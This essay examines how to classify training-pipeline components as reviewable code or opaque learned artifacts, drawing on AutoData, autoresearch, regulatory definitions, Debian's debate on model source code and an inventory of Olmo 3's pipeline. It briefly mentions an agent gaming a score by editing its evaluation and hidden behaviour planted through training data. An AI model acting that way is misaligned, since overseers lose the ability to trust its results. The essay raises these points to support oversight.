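# Classifying pipeline components as reviewable code or opaque learned artifacts

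## What is being classified and why it matters

A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw text into a language model. Programs download web pages, discard most of them, cut the rest into short pieces, feed the pieces to the model and measure how well it has learned. People write some of these steps as ordinary programs. Other steps depend on files of numbers that a fitting procedure produced from data, and a person can't tell what the numbers will do by reading them. Classifying a pipeline's components means deciding which ones people can review as code and which ones they can only test from outside. The question has become practical because AI agents now propose changes to pipelines. One way to keep human review of that work is to let the agents change only code, which requires a definition of code.

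*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case in which AI agents worked on a single step, choosing training documents. Each agent had to write a program that picked 14,374,266 documents from NVIDIA's ClimbMix, a collection of about 553 million English documents. The best program on one of the paper's two measures is 13 lines of pseudocode. It picks a third of its selection, 4,791,422 documents, at random. For each of the remaining 9,582,844 places, it draws three candidates, scores them, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the highest. The score favours varied wording and text that is easy to predict, and it marks down documents of unusual length.

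A programmer can read the program in one sitting, but its output also depends on trained models. To tell how easy each document is to predict, the program looks up a number already computed by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base, a language model with about half a billion parameters. It also adjusts the scores within 576 categories of topic and format, which two trained classifiers assigned. A reviewer must decide whether to classify this change as code that a person can read or as a trained file that nobody can.

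### Programs, learned files and the parts of a pipeline

A component is one step of a pipeline together with everything that determines its output: the program, its stored values, its settings and any model it calls. The component therefore includes the half-billion-value model as well as the 13 lines. A parameter is one stored number that affects the output. The decision rule is the mapping from an input to the component's output, such as from a document to "keep" or "drop".

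Many pipelines make that decision with a classifier, a program that gives each item a label or a score. One of the baselines that Meng and colleagues tried is the filter from DataComp-LM, an open project on training data. DataComp-LM trained this filter with fastText, a tool for building text classifiers. The examples of good text were posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions and answers. The rest were ordinary web text. From these examples, fastText set the classifier's parameters so that documents like the good ones score high. A filter can then keep only the documents that score above a threshold, such as 0.9.

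This filter also shows how a learned file differs from a program. Meng and colleagues refitted it for their own pool by replacing the second pile with documents from ClimbMix. Refitting requires no change to the scoring program, but it produces a new file of numbers, and documents that passed under the old file may fail under the new one. Such a file is a learned artifact, meaning that its values were fitted to data rather than chosen by a person.

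Three other kinds of component come up often. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads, using a list that a program usually derives from sample text. Mixture weights are the shares of training data that the pipeline draws from each source, such as news or computer code. A prompted judge combines written instructions, which anyone can read, with a language model, a very large learned artifact that applies them to score or label items. Meng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to count the false factual claims, the reasoning steps and the invalid reasoning steps in each of a subset of their documents.

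### What depends on the label

A reviewer reads a change line by line before it takes effect if it counts as code, but relies on behavioural testing if it counts as a learned artifact, because reading a learned artifact is pointless. Behavioural testing means running the component and measuring its output. During their search, Meng and colleagues tested each candidate program by training four small language models on 880,000 documents sampled from those it had picked, at about ten minutes a run.

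Testing of this kind finds large faults but can miss small ones. In the final comparison, on models of 125 million parameters, the refitted DataComp-LM filter did worse than picking documents at random, scoring 0.9954 bits per byte against 0.9484. (Bits per byte measures how much information a model still needs to reproduce unseen text, so lower is better.) The 13-line program scored 0.9475, which is 0.0009 better than random choice. If a filter wrongly dropped one document in 100,000, all on the same subject, it would lose about 144 of 14.4 million documents, and the average score on unseen text would hardly move. A reviewer who could read the rule might see the exclusion written there.

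Mislabeling a component does harm in either direction. If a team labels a learned component "code", it will approve the component after reading only the few lines that load it. Labeling ordinary code "opaque" means the team gives up a check it could have made, and may bar an agent from useful work without improving safety. Even a correct "code" label doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the component. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

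The label matters most when no person reviews individual changes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 1,197 experiments on three training tasks, and after the launch no human chose a proposal, edited a recipe or repaired a failed run. The agents could edit only the files on a list, and were also constrained by checks and an evaluator outside those files. In a set-up like this, people exercise their judgment before the work begins, when they decide which files go on the list.

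### The boundary in autoresearch

The best-known list of this kind covers the three files that matter in *autoresearch*, a small repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published in March. In it, an agent improves a language model overnight. The human writes program.md, the agent's instructions in plain English. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and the training loop. Neither changes prepare.py, which downloads the data, trains the tokenizer and defines the evaluation. The agent alters train.py, trains for five minutes and keeps the change if bits per byte went down, repeating this about a hundred times a night.

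*autoresearch Does Not Really Rewrite Training Code. It Rewrites Research Operations* (2026), a blog post by someone who tried the repository on a laptop, describes the same division. The script prepare.py finished and produced a tokenizer, but train.py failed for lack of a suitable graphics library on Windows.

Karpathy gives the agent one file to edit because this "keeps the scope manageable and diffs reviewable" (a diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes). *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) puts the training script at about 630 lines, which a person can read. But the boundary between what the agent can and cannot edit does not separate code from learned artifacts. The agent cannot edit the tokenizer, which is learned, or a good deal of plain code, including the evaluation. It makes sense to close off the evaluation however readable it is, since an agent that could edit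 it could improve the score without improving the model. The agent can edit the batch size, the learning rate and other numbers that are easy to read but may be hard to justify.

Other projects have chosen differently which components to fix and which to give to agents. Ning and colleagues prepared the tokenizer files before launch in one task, but in another they assigned the tokenizer to one of ten agents as its specialty. The benchmark in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) nearly reverses Karpathy's arrangement by freezing the model and the training recipe and having the agents write the rules for choosing data. Each choice suits its experiment, but none rests on a general test of what a reviewer can understand.

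He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoResearch Moment*, think autoresearch is valuable mainly because it exposes this boundary, which larger systems tend to hide. They want researchers to publish the boundary with their results, as a record of what the agent could search and what people still had to govern.

A list of files can also miss learned components created during a run. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. One method the agents found, "Overlap Density", fits on a page of pseudocode. When it runs, it fits a small classifier to the strong model's internal representations, then uses the result and three other signals to discard half of the training examples. The agent submitted only code, but running it created a new learned artifact that helped choose the training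 data. Wen and colleagues report that humans can understand their agents' ideas for now, but expect ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only outcomes.

### An earlier proposal to do without opaque parts

Two years before autoresearch, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) made a more radical proposal in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, that language models write AI systems in plain code, one pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) at a time. Reviewers would check each request before merging it, and people could then trace any behaviour to the change that introduced it. As evidence that plain code can achieve a lot, the paper cites the chess program Stockfish, whose rating rose from 2748 to 3528 over ten versions while its code levelled off at about 14,000 lines.

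Segerie and Gédéon's own prototype was a hybrid. To recognise one class of flower pictures, they trained separate tiny networks to detect petals, flower centres, leaves and stems, and joined them according to a written scheme. No network had more than 1,000 parameters, and the one for whole flower heads had 25. They could replace the petal network with another trained separately, with no noticeable loss. The complete system was 76% accurate on a test where guessing would give 50%, while a single conventional network of about 1,000 parameters reached 92%.

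The 16-point gap comes from an early attempt on one class of images, so it is weak evidence of what a serious effort might achieve. It matters more that the two researchers allowed small networks in a design meant to be readable. They reasoned that people can understand small networks well, which leaves open what it takes to understand one.

### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three things a person can know about a computational system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with the hardware and input data used. Creel argues that a system can have any one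 of these without the others.

A filter might drop every document of fewer than 50 words. A reviewer can learn that algorithm from one sentence and still not know how the code counts words. If the code uses a library function that splits text at spaces, it may count a long Japanese article as only a handful of words and drop it, because Japanese does not put spaces between words. Reading the library's source would show how it counts words, but not whether last night's run received whole articles or ones that a faulty download had cut off after 40 words.

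Errors like the one with the spaces occur in serious software. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed.

With a neural network, the hard part is usually working out what rule it follows. Someone who has the parameters and an input can, at least for a smaller network, trace every multiplication to the final answer, but the trace does not reveal what rule the multiplications add up to or why the network sorts pictures as it does. Creel therefore says such a network lacks functional transparency, even though its calculations are open to inspection. A footnote in the same paper distinguishes two algorithms in machine learning: the one that does the learning and the one that learning produces. This matters for pipelines because a person can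 know the first thoroughly without knowing the second. For example, anyone who reads prepare.py can learn how it trains a tokenizer without knowing the algorithm that results from the training.

As a working definition, a component is reviewable if a competent reviewer with a stated amount of time can predict its output on new inputs and explain why its makers built it that way. It is opaque if the reviewer cannot, even when every byte is open to inspection. The definition needs a time limit because, as Creel points out, one could in principle check any program step by step, but checking a long enough program would take more than a human lifetime.

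The demand for a reason goes beyond Creel's three kinds, which concern how a system works, not why someone chose a given value. For example, the 13-line program from *AutoData* subtracts up to half of a category's average score from each document in that category. Meng and colleagues explain that the subtraction keeps common categories from crowding out the rest, but the same explanation would fit a third or two thirds. Such a value is legible but unexplained, meaning that it is easy to read but there is no known reason for choosing it over another. Human programmers also write code like this. Creel discusses climate models full of "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason, and treats them as a source of opacity in handwritten code.

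### Five candidate criteria

Checking every component directly against the definition of "reviewable" would take a great deal of expert time, so a team will want some simpler sign to go by. There are five candidates:

- Size: a component counts as code if it has few enough parameters.
- Readable decision rule: it counts as code if a reviewer can follow how it gets from an input to an output.
- Values fitted to data: it counts as a learned artifact if a fitting procedure, and no person, set its values.
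- Reproducibility: it counts as code if others can rebuild it from reviewed source and data, either bitwise (they get an identical file) or functionally (they get a different file that makes the same decisions within a stated tolerance).
- Ease of replacement: it counts as code if a hand-written rule could do its job with little loss.

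## Where banks, lawmakers and Debian have drawn the line

Several institutions had to make a similar classification before anyone let AI agents edit pipelines. US bank regulators had to define "model", the European Union had to define "AI system", and New York City had to decide which hiring tools use machine learning. Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, has argued over what counts as the source code of a trained model. Each used a different property to draw the line, and the differences are easiest to see when every test is applied to the same component.

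A fastText filter like DataComp-LM's averages learned numbers for the words in a document and converts the result into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples. The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers come from a fitting procedure.

### Statistical theory in US bank guidance

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on the models banks rely on. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet's. It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software if no such theory underpins its design or use.

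Under this definition the fastText filter is probably a model, because it turns text into an estimate and its numbers were set by a method based on statistical theory. Deterministic software is exempt only if theory played no part in its design, and theory played the main part in the design of this filter. A bank could still object that averaging is simple arithmetic and that the filter always gives the same document the same score, but it would have a stronger case disputing the word "complex", for which the agencies give no measure. A rule that drops documents of fewer than 50 words is not a model under any interpretation of the definition.

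So a calculation counts as a model because of the theory behind it, whether or not anyone fitted its numbers to data. An economist who derived an elaborate loss formula from theory and chose every constant by hand would still have made a model, even if a colleague could read all of it.

Even after a bank classifies a component as a model, the agencies expect validators to examine its "conceptual soundness", including its design, assumptions and choice of data, and to compare its estimates with later outcomes. They accept that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. The effort should grow with the amount of business that depends on the model and should also reflect the model's purpose. A pipeline team could treat a fastText filter the same way, by reading the training script and a sample of the training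 examples, then testing the trained model file.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are new and changing fast, but still expect banks to work out suitable controls for them. If a team borrowed the guidance's definition of a model for its pipeline, the fastText filter would be a model that needs validation, while a prompted judge would have no classification, even though it relies on a far larger learned artifact.

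### Rules written by people in the EU guidelines

The EU's AI Act applies to any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital in the law's explanatory preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) explain how to apply both passages.

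The Commission uses a spam detector as its example of supervised learning, which means learning from labelled data. The detector learns patterns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, then uses them to sort new emails. DataComp-LM's filter also learned from two labelled sets of text, so by this example it is an AI system.

A few pages later the Commission lists systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition. They include systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and the Commission names linear and logistic regression as examples. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, which is also the last step of a two-label fastText filter. The Commission excludes these methods because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as a sign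 of that, and linear text classifiers have been in use for decades.

The guidelines also exclude "simple prediction systems", meaning any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission's examples are much cruder than a linear classifier. One predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and another always forecasts a stock's historical average price. A developer could argue that a linear classifier is such a rule, so the filter is automatically excluded, but that stretches the text. The filter therefore matches the description of a system the law covers, but can also be read as matching two descriptions of systems it doesn't cover.

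The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, objected to these passages when the Commission first published them in February 2025, and the July text keeps them. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the ICCL argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it serves optimisation, so the law applies when an authority uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public assistance. The ICCL also points to a contradiction. Under the recital, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing.

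The ICCL's reading is more convincing because it keeps the spam detector within the definition of an AI system, as the Commission does. On that reading, a fastText filter is also an AI system because it decides which documents to keep. But the answer then depends on the filter's job. The Commission excludes a learned model that approximates cloud physics in a weather simulation, although such a model may be much harder to understand than a list of word weights.

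Two of the Commission's reasons are that a method has been in use for a long time and that a basic rule could perform as well. The ICCL calls both strange. Long use doesn't help a reviewer, because an old method can still produce a file whose effects nobody can predict. The comparison with a basic rule is more useful and resembles the criterion of ease of replacement, but it shows only that a team could do without the component, not that the team could understand it.

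Knowing that people wrote a system's contents doesn't settle every case either. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied, but it excludes a chess program that searches ahead and rates positions by a hand-written formula. Its guidelines are not binding, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically. It adds that the vast majority of AI systems are subject to no duties under the Act.

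### Inputs and weights chosen by a computer in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers only tools that use machine learning or a related technique, help to make employment decisions, and substantially assist or replace human discretion.

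The city's rules, which LexBlog reproduces, set a two-part test for machine learning. The tool must generate a prediction or a classification, and a computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters to improve accuracy. An earlier draft covered only techniques that also allowed developers to refine the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or with training and testing data, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* (2023). The city dropped that condition in April 2023.

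A fastText filter easily passes this test, since it classifies documents and a computer set the importance of every word. So does a much simpler tool in which a recruiter picks five facts about each applicant, such as years of experience, and a program fits one weight to each. The computer has chosen only the weights, but "at least in part" is enough. A reviewer could read the five weights in a minute and work out any applicant's score by hand. The test identifies components with values fitted to data, including some that are easy to read.

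A tool that passes the machine-learning test may still fall outside the law, depending on its use. The city council expressly excluded junk email filters, firewalls, antivirus software and spreadsheets, as tools that do not materially affect people. The law would apply to a fastText classifier that an employer used to rank job applications, but not to the identical file if a laboratory used it to rank web pages, even though the numbers in it would be just as hard to interpret.

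Tests based on who chose the values are also harder to apply when AI agents write the code. Agents wrote the 13-line program from *AutoData*, including the weights in its score. If an agent counts as a computer, then a computer identified the inputs and their importance, and the program would count as machine learning under New York's wording even if it called no trained model. The EU exclusion has a similar gap, because it covers rules defined only by "natural persons". When regulators wrote these tests, they could assume that a person had written any readable rule. In a pipeline that agents edit, that assumption fails for the changes a team most wants to review.

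The New York label triggers an audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In LexBlog's example, a tool selects 300 of 500 men and 200 of 400 women, which gives selection rates of 60% and 50%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.833. The auditor can calculate this without knowing how the tool works, and the law doesn't require the employer to act on the result.

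A team could audit a text filter in the same way, by comparing how often it keeps documents on different subjects. But New York lets auditors exclude from the calculation any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a selection of 14.4 million documents, 2% is 288,000, so an audit under that rule could miss the loss of an entire subject.

### Debian and the source code of a model

Debian admits a program to the main section of its archive only if it meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require source code. Developers commonly define source code as the "preferred form for modification", the form a programmer would choose to edit. For ordinary software, that is the text a person wrote, not the machine code compiled from it. The developer Mo Zhou proposed a rule for trained models in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), which opened for discussion on 21 April. Under this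 rule, a model released without its original training data or training program would fail the guidelines, even under a free licence, and could not enter the main section.

Zhou's central argument, in the rationale that Debian published, is an analogy between training and compiling. A compiler turns emacs.c, a source file of the text editor Emacs, into a runnable program. Training software turns data into a model. By this analogy, the training data is the model's source code, just as emacs.c is source code for the editor.

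People adapt published models without the training data, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Zhou replies that this is only one kind of modification. A developer who wants to change the tokenizer to support a new language, or to alter the model's architecture, needs the data and the training program. Without the data, a distributor repairing a security flaw can only replace the whole file or apply a set of changed numbers that nobody but the original author understands.

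In a reply on Debian's mailing list, Russ Allbery (2025) went further and argued that source code should also let people audit a program and see how its makers built it. Allbery accepted that a model's weights, its learned parameters, are enough for some modifications, but could not learn from them how the makers had labelled their data or what other decisions they had made. This is close to the second half of the definition of "reviewable", the requirement for a reason. Allbery also worried that someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. Such behaviour is hard to find even with the data, and without the data an investigator has to reverse-engineer the model.

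The case for treating weights as source drew on everyday use of Rspamd, an email filter whose users train its classifiers on messages they have received. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, Sam Hartman (2025) described using it without keeping all of those messages. When the filter makes mistakes, Hartman adjusts the existing weights by training it on more messages, without going back to the original data. Readers of the Linux news site LWN had a similar argument in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025). One held that weights differ from a compiled program because people can study them and build new models from them. Another answered that even experts struggle to change a model to correct a particular fault.

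Hartman's example shows that weights can be the form people prefer to modify, but not that they are reviewable. Someone who trains a spam filter on another message changes its numbers without reading any of them. Access to the training data doesn't make a model reviewable either. A reviewer can read any one document in a collection of 14 million, but not all of them, and would still have to run the filter to learn its score for the next document.

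The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, offers a compromise. Its questions and answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reject equating training data with source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use the data when they modify a trained model. The definition instead requires a description of the training data, called Data Information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must also release the code and parameters, and the Open Source Initiative lists all legally shareable training data as part of the preferred form for modifying a system.

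Aigars Mahinovs (2025) adapted this idea for Debian in *Draft: Proposal Alternative*. His proposal would treat the description of the data as the source code and the data itself as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler writes. If rebuilding a model cost too much, its makers would have to provide a way to modify the finished model directly. Others in Debian had already rejected this approach. A contributor to the thread *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition"* (2024) thought following the Initiative would substantially weaken Debian's guidelines.

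Zhou would admit the DataComp-LM filter to the main section only with its training examples, but these include Reddit posts, which rarely carry a free-software licence. Mahinovs would accept a full description of the examples instead. Hartman would probably accept the weights with whatever data and scripts its makers still had, if people could modify the filter in practice.

### Small models that strained the proposal

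Most of the debate concerned large language models, which Debian lacked the resources to retrain, but the harder cases were small models. GNU Backgammon, which Debian already distributes, contains a neural network of less than 1 MiB (about a million bytes). According to figures from Stefano Zacchiroli, which Smedegaard (2025) quotes in a reply, its training data is about 80 MiB and is available online, as is the training code. Size was no obstacle, but the data had no licence, and the training code was written for Python 2, an obsolete version of the language.

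Allbery, who had once maintained the backgammon package, had often changed its ordinary code but had never thought of changing the training data. Allbery found it simplest and most consistent to treat the weights as compiled output and the training data as source, but doubted that Debian could work that way. Retraining might take more computing power than Debian wanted to use, and without it nobody could be sure that the data was the real source. Random steps in training might also prevent the new weights from exactly matching the originals, and many developers would have thrown the data away.

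Jonas Smedegaard added the case of Tesseract, a program that reads text from images. Its developers had described their training data as "all the WWW", and other comments mentioned fonts without free licences.

People disagreed most sharply about spam filters. Senders of spam do not license their messages, so nobody can lawfully publish a realistic training set as free software. Allbery had a database of this kind and thought it useful, but accepted that it isn't free software and that Debian need not distribute it. Hartman thought a rule with this result must be wrong. Debian had often rejected programs because their owners refused to grant the necessary rights, but this rule would exclude any effective spam filter, however willing its owner was. A filter trained only on freely licensed messages would work much worse.

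In an appendix that Debian published with the proposal, Zhou expected that almost no useful existing model could enter the main section. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025 because the community was "underprepared" to vote (*withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025). Hartman withdrew a competing proposal on 8 May (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025).

Before trying again, Zhou sketched a scan of the whole archive to find out which packages the rule would affect. It would flag for human inspection any data file in a text format such as JSON that held more than 1,000 numbers, any file in a format that usually stores arrays of numbers, and any binary file of unknown type. The scan would miss a fitted table of 900 numbers in a text file, and might miss a larger one pasted into a program.

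The question stayed open. In a November 2025 talk, *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Andrea Pappacoda pointed out that not all AI models are large language models. Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) had offered a stricter alternative, which would require a model's makers to honour the licence of every work they trained on. Glaser submitted it again in February 2026.

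In August 2026, Debian voted on whether contributors may use generative AI in their own work. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor forbids it. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, whatever tool produced it. The resolution settles how Debian treats ordinary code written by an AI system, and unlike the New York and EU tests, it gives no weight to who or what wrote the code. It leaves open whether training data is source code.

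### What each rule was for

The bank regulators wanted to prevent financial losses and bad decisions caused by faulty estimates. An estimate can be wrong whether or not its formula is readable, so they didn't need to separate fitted values from chosen ones. The EU's lawmakers wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights without regulating every spreadsheet, which explains why the Commission excluded a long list of familiar methods. New York's council was concerned with discrimination in hiring, so it made the label depend on whether a tool affects people's jobs and required an audit comparing results between groups.

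Debian's developers wanted to protect users' freedom to study and change their software, so they asked whether users have what the original author had. That question is closer to a pipeline reviewer's than the questions behind the other three rules are. With the training examples and the script, a reviewer can find out how DataComp-LM's filter was made and what its makers treated as good text, but must still run the filter to learn which documents it will drop.

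## Listing the parts of a pipeline before classifying them

A fastText filter is easy to examine because its program and trained file are both visible. In a full pipeline, a reviewer first has to find the trained files, and some are inside steps that look like ordinary code. The team therefore needs to list the components before labeling them.

Each entry covers everything that determines the component's output, in four fields:

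- Program: the code that runs, with its version and settings.
- Stored values: everything the program looks up, such as trained parameters, word lists, thresholds and scores from an earlier step.
- Origin: the process and data that produced those values.
- Model calls: any model that the program queries while it runs.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published enough about its Olmo 3 language models to fill in most of these fields. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts documents into 24 topics, such as politics and health. Its program is fastText, and its stored values are in a trained file that anyone can download. Its origin is a training run on two sets of examples. A Llama model had labelled the first set for an earlier, larger classifier, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labelled the second, which has 506,746 examples. The last field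 is empty because the finished classifier calls none of these models.

Stored values and model calls need separate fields because they change in different ways. The 13-line program from *AutoData* looks up numbers that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base computed earlier, and those numbers stay the same until somebody recomputes them. If a program queries a model on another company's server, that company may replace the model between runs.

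Changing the model can change the output even if the instructions stay the same. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of mathematical web pages that a Llama model had rewritten, but its licence would have required them to put "Llama" in the name of their own model. They gave the same prompt and source pages to Qwen3 32B instead. This produced a larger dataset, probably because Qwen3 is "chattier".

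The boundaries between pipeline steps are partly a choice. To keep private information out of the training data, Ettinger and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma 3 12B to look for sensitive details on the first page of each PDF. They prompted the smaller Gemma 3 4B to identify the type of document, then applied written rules to the answers. For example, the rules allow a conference paper to name its authors' employers but remove a bank statement with the same details. If this filter is listed as one component, that component depends on two models. Listing it as three separates out the rules, which a person can read and an agent might be allowed to edit. The split is more useful as long as the entry for the rules lists the models' answers among its stored values, so that the rules don't appear to work alone.

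### Why file types and repositories are poor guides

It would be quicker to count every Python file as code and every binary file as learned, or to count everything in the code repository as code. A language filter shows why this fails. In its simplest form, it takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
import fasttext
model = fasttext.load_model("lid.176.bin")

def keep(text):
    labels, scores = model.predict(text.replace("\n", " "))
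    return labels[0] == "__label__en" and scores[0] >= 0.65
```

A reviewer can see that the script keeps a document if its score for English is at least 0.65. But the score comes from lid.176.bin, a trained model file that fastText's developers published, and somebody could replace that file without changing the script. Olmo 3's pipeline uses this model and threshold, and the step removed 6.2 billion documents.

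File type is also an unreliable guide to whether a component was learned. A tokenizer's list or a table of mixture weights is often a text file, stored beside settings that people typed by hand, while a binary file may contain only a compiled program. Repositories are unreliable guides too, because open code can be used with a learned artifact. Ai2's deduplication tool, Duplodocus, is an open repository of Rust code, but to find near-duplicates among web pages, Ettinger and colleagues first cut each page into tokens with p50k, an OpenAI tokenizer. Which pages count as near-duplicates therefore depends partly on a learned list.

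### An inventory of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good pipeline to practise on because Ai2 released its data, code and intermediate models. It is also still the latest full-size model in the series. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents training software for the next generation, and the five models in *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 2026) have at most 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3.

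Ettinger and colleagues first trained Olmo 3 on about 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and PDFs, then on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text, and then on long documents. In the last stages, they trained it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and with rewards, which are scores for the model's own attempts at a task.

| Step | What runs | Reads learned values? | Which values, or why not |
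|---|---|---|---|
| Text from web pages | Resiliparse, a web-page parser | No | Written rules |
| Address, length, symbol and repetition filters | Blocklists and numerical limits | No | Written rules, some kept because they did well in experiments |
| Language of web pages | fastText | Yes | The downloaded lid.176 file |
| Exact copies and repeated passages | Hashes and a search for shared strings | No | Direct comparison of text |
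| Near-duplicates | MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap | Yes | The p50k tokenizer, for web pages |
| Topic | fastText | Yes | A file trained on labels from three models |
| Quality of web pages | fastText | Yes | A file trained to prefer chatbot conversations, instructions and explanations to ordinary web text |
| Language of PDFs | Lingua, a language detector | Yes | Language statistics supplied with the library |
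| Text from PDFs | olmOCR, with a simpler tool as fallback | Yes | A vision-language model, which reads images of pages |
| Private information in PDFs | Two prompts and written rules | Yes | Gemma 3 12B and 4B |
| Tables, numbers and remaining foreign text in PDFs | Numerical limits and a language check | Unclear | No named tool for the language check |
| Mixing | A sampler | Yes | Shares fitted to the results of many small models |
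| Tokenization | A tokenizer | Yes | A list derived from OpenAI's cl100k |
| Synthetic text | Prompts and scripts | Yes | Several Qwen, GPT and OLMo 2 models |
| Removal of test questions | decon, which finds shared token sequences | Borderline | Rarity weights computed from the tests |
| Choice of long documents | The compression program gzip | No | Drops the most and least compressible fifths |
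| Example answers | Prompts and filters | Yes | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Better and worse answers | Prompts and, for some pairs, a judge | Yes | Mainly Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, with a GPT judge |
| Difficulty filter | Eight attempts at each problem | Yes | An earlier version of the model in training |
| Rewards for mathematics, code and exact instructions | Answer comparison, test cases and written checks | No | Rules, though models wrote many of the test cases |
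| Rewards for chat | A prompted judge | Yes | Qwen3 32B |

Of these 21 steps, 14 read learned values, five do not and two are uncertain. The totals depend on how one divides the steps, and the table omits evaluation and some smaller filters. The borderline case is decon, which gives more weight to a match if the shared sequence is rare among the test questions. A person chose the formula for rarity, but the numbers come from counts over the test questions. A reviewer could reproduce any of these numbers by hand, unlike the values in a fastText file.

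The count is a poor measure of how much each step matters. The written limits on length, symbols and repetition removed about 192 billion web documents, roughly 30 times as many as the language filter did. The learned quality scores then had a large effect on the remaining documents, because within each topic the mixing step dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the web text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

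### Where learned parts hide

Libraries often contain learned components that are easy to miss. A programmer can call Lingua to identify the language of a text without ever handling the statistics behind the answer. A document parser may be a set of written rules, like Resiliparse, or may contain a whole vision-language model, like olmOCR, although both turn a file into text. Ettinger and colleagues generated questions about long documents by first extracting noun phrases, but they name no tool for this step. Many programs do it with a trained tagger that labels each word by part of speech, but written grammar rules can do it too, so a reviewer would have to read the code to find out which was used.

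A library may also download learned parts by default, such as a tokenizer's list or a model, the first time a program needs them, and a later release may download different ones. An entry that gives only a tool's name is therefore incomplete. Even a single dataset may need several version numbers. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used olmOCR versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53 on their PDFs.

A deduplication step can also hide a model much larger than a tokenizer. Olmo 3's deduplication steps compare strings of text, but some pipelines compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to documents so that similar texts get similar lists. The comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic and a threshold, but the model that produced the embeddings determines which documents count as similar, and it may have run months earlier on another machine.

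The parts of a pipeline include any classifiers that were used to filter its ready-made datasets. More than 9% of Olmo 3's first-stage tokens come from Stack-Edu and FineMath, collections of code and mathematical pages that Hugging Face had already filtered with trained classifiers. Ai2's own scripts don't need to load those classifiers, but the classifiers still affected which text Olmo 3 was trained on.

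Labels and text from other models are the hardest parts to notice. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic supply about 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the second stage. (Five billion of these come from Flan, a collection of existing test questions fitted into templates.) For several datasets, the code rewards also depend on models. A program runs the tests and counts the passes, but models wrote both the tests and the solutions used to check them. Ettinger and colleagues kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests it had failed. A mistake in the solution could therefore remove a correct test.

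Such text can also influence steps that don't take it as input. Ettinger and colleagues chose the mixture weights that fitted formulas predicted would give the lowest average bits per byte on a set of test tasks. Some tasks involved programming languages for which no reference solutions were available, so o4-mini wrote solutions in 16 languages. The training mixture therefore depends slightly on how o4-mini writes code, and a reviewer could not discover this from the mixture weights.

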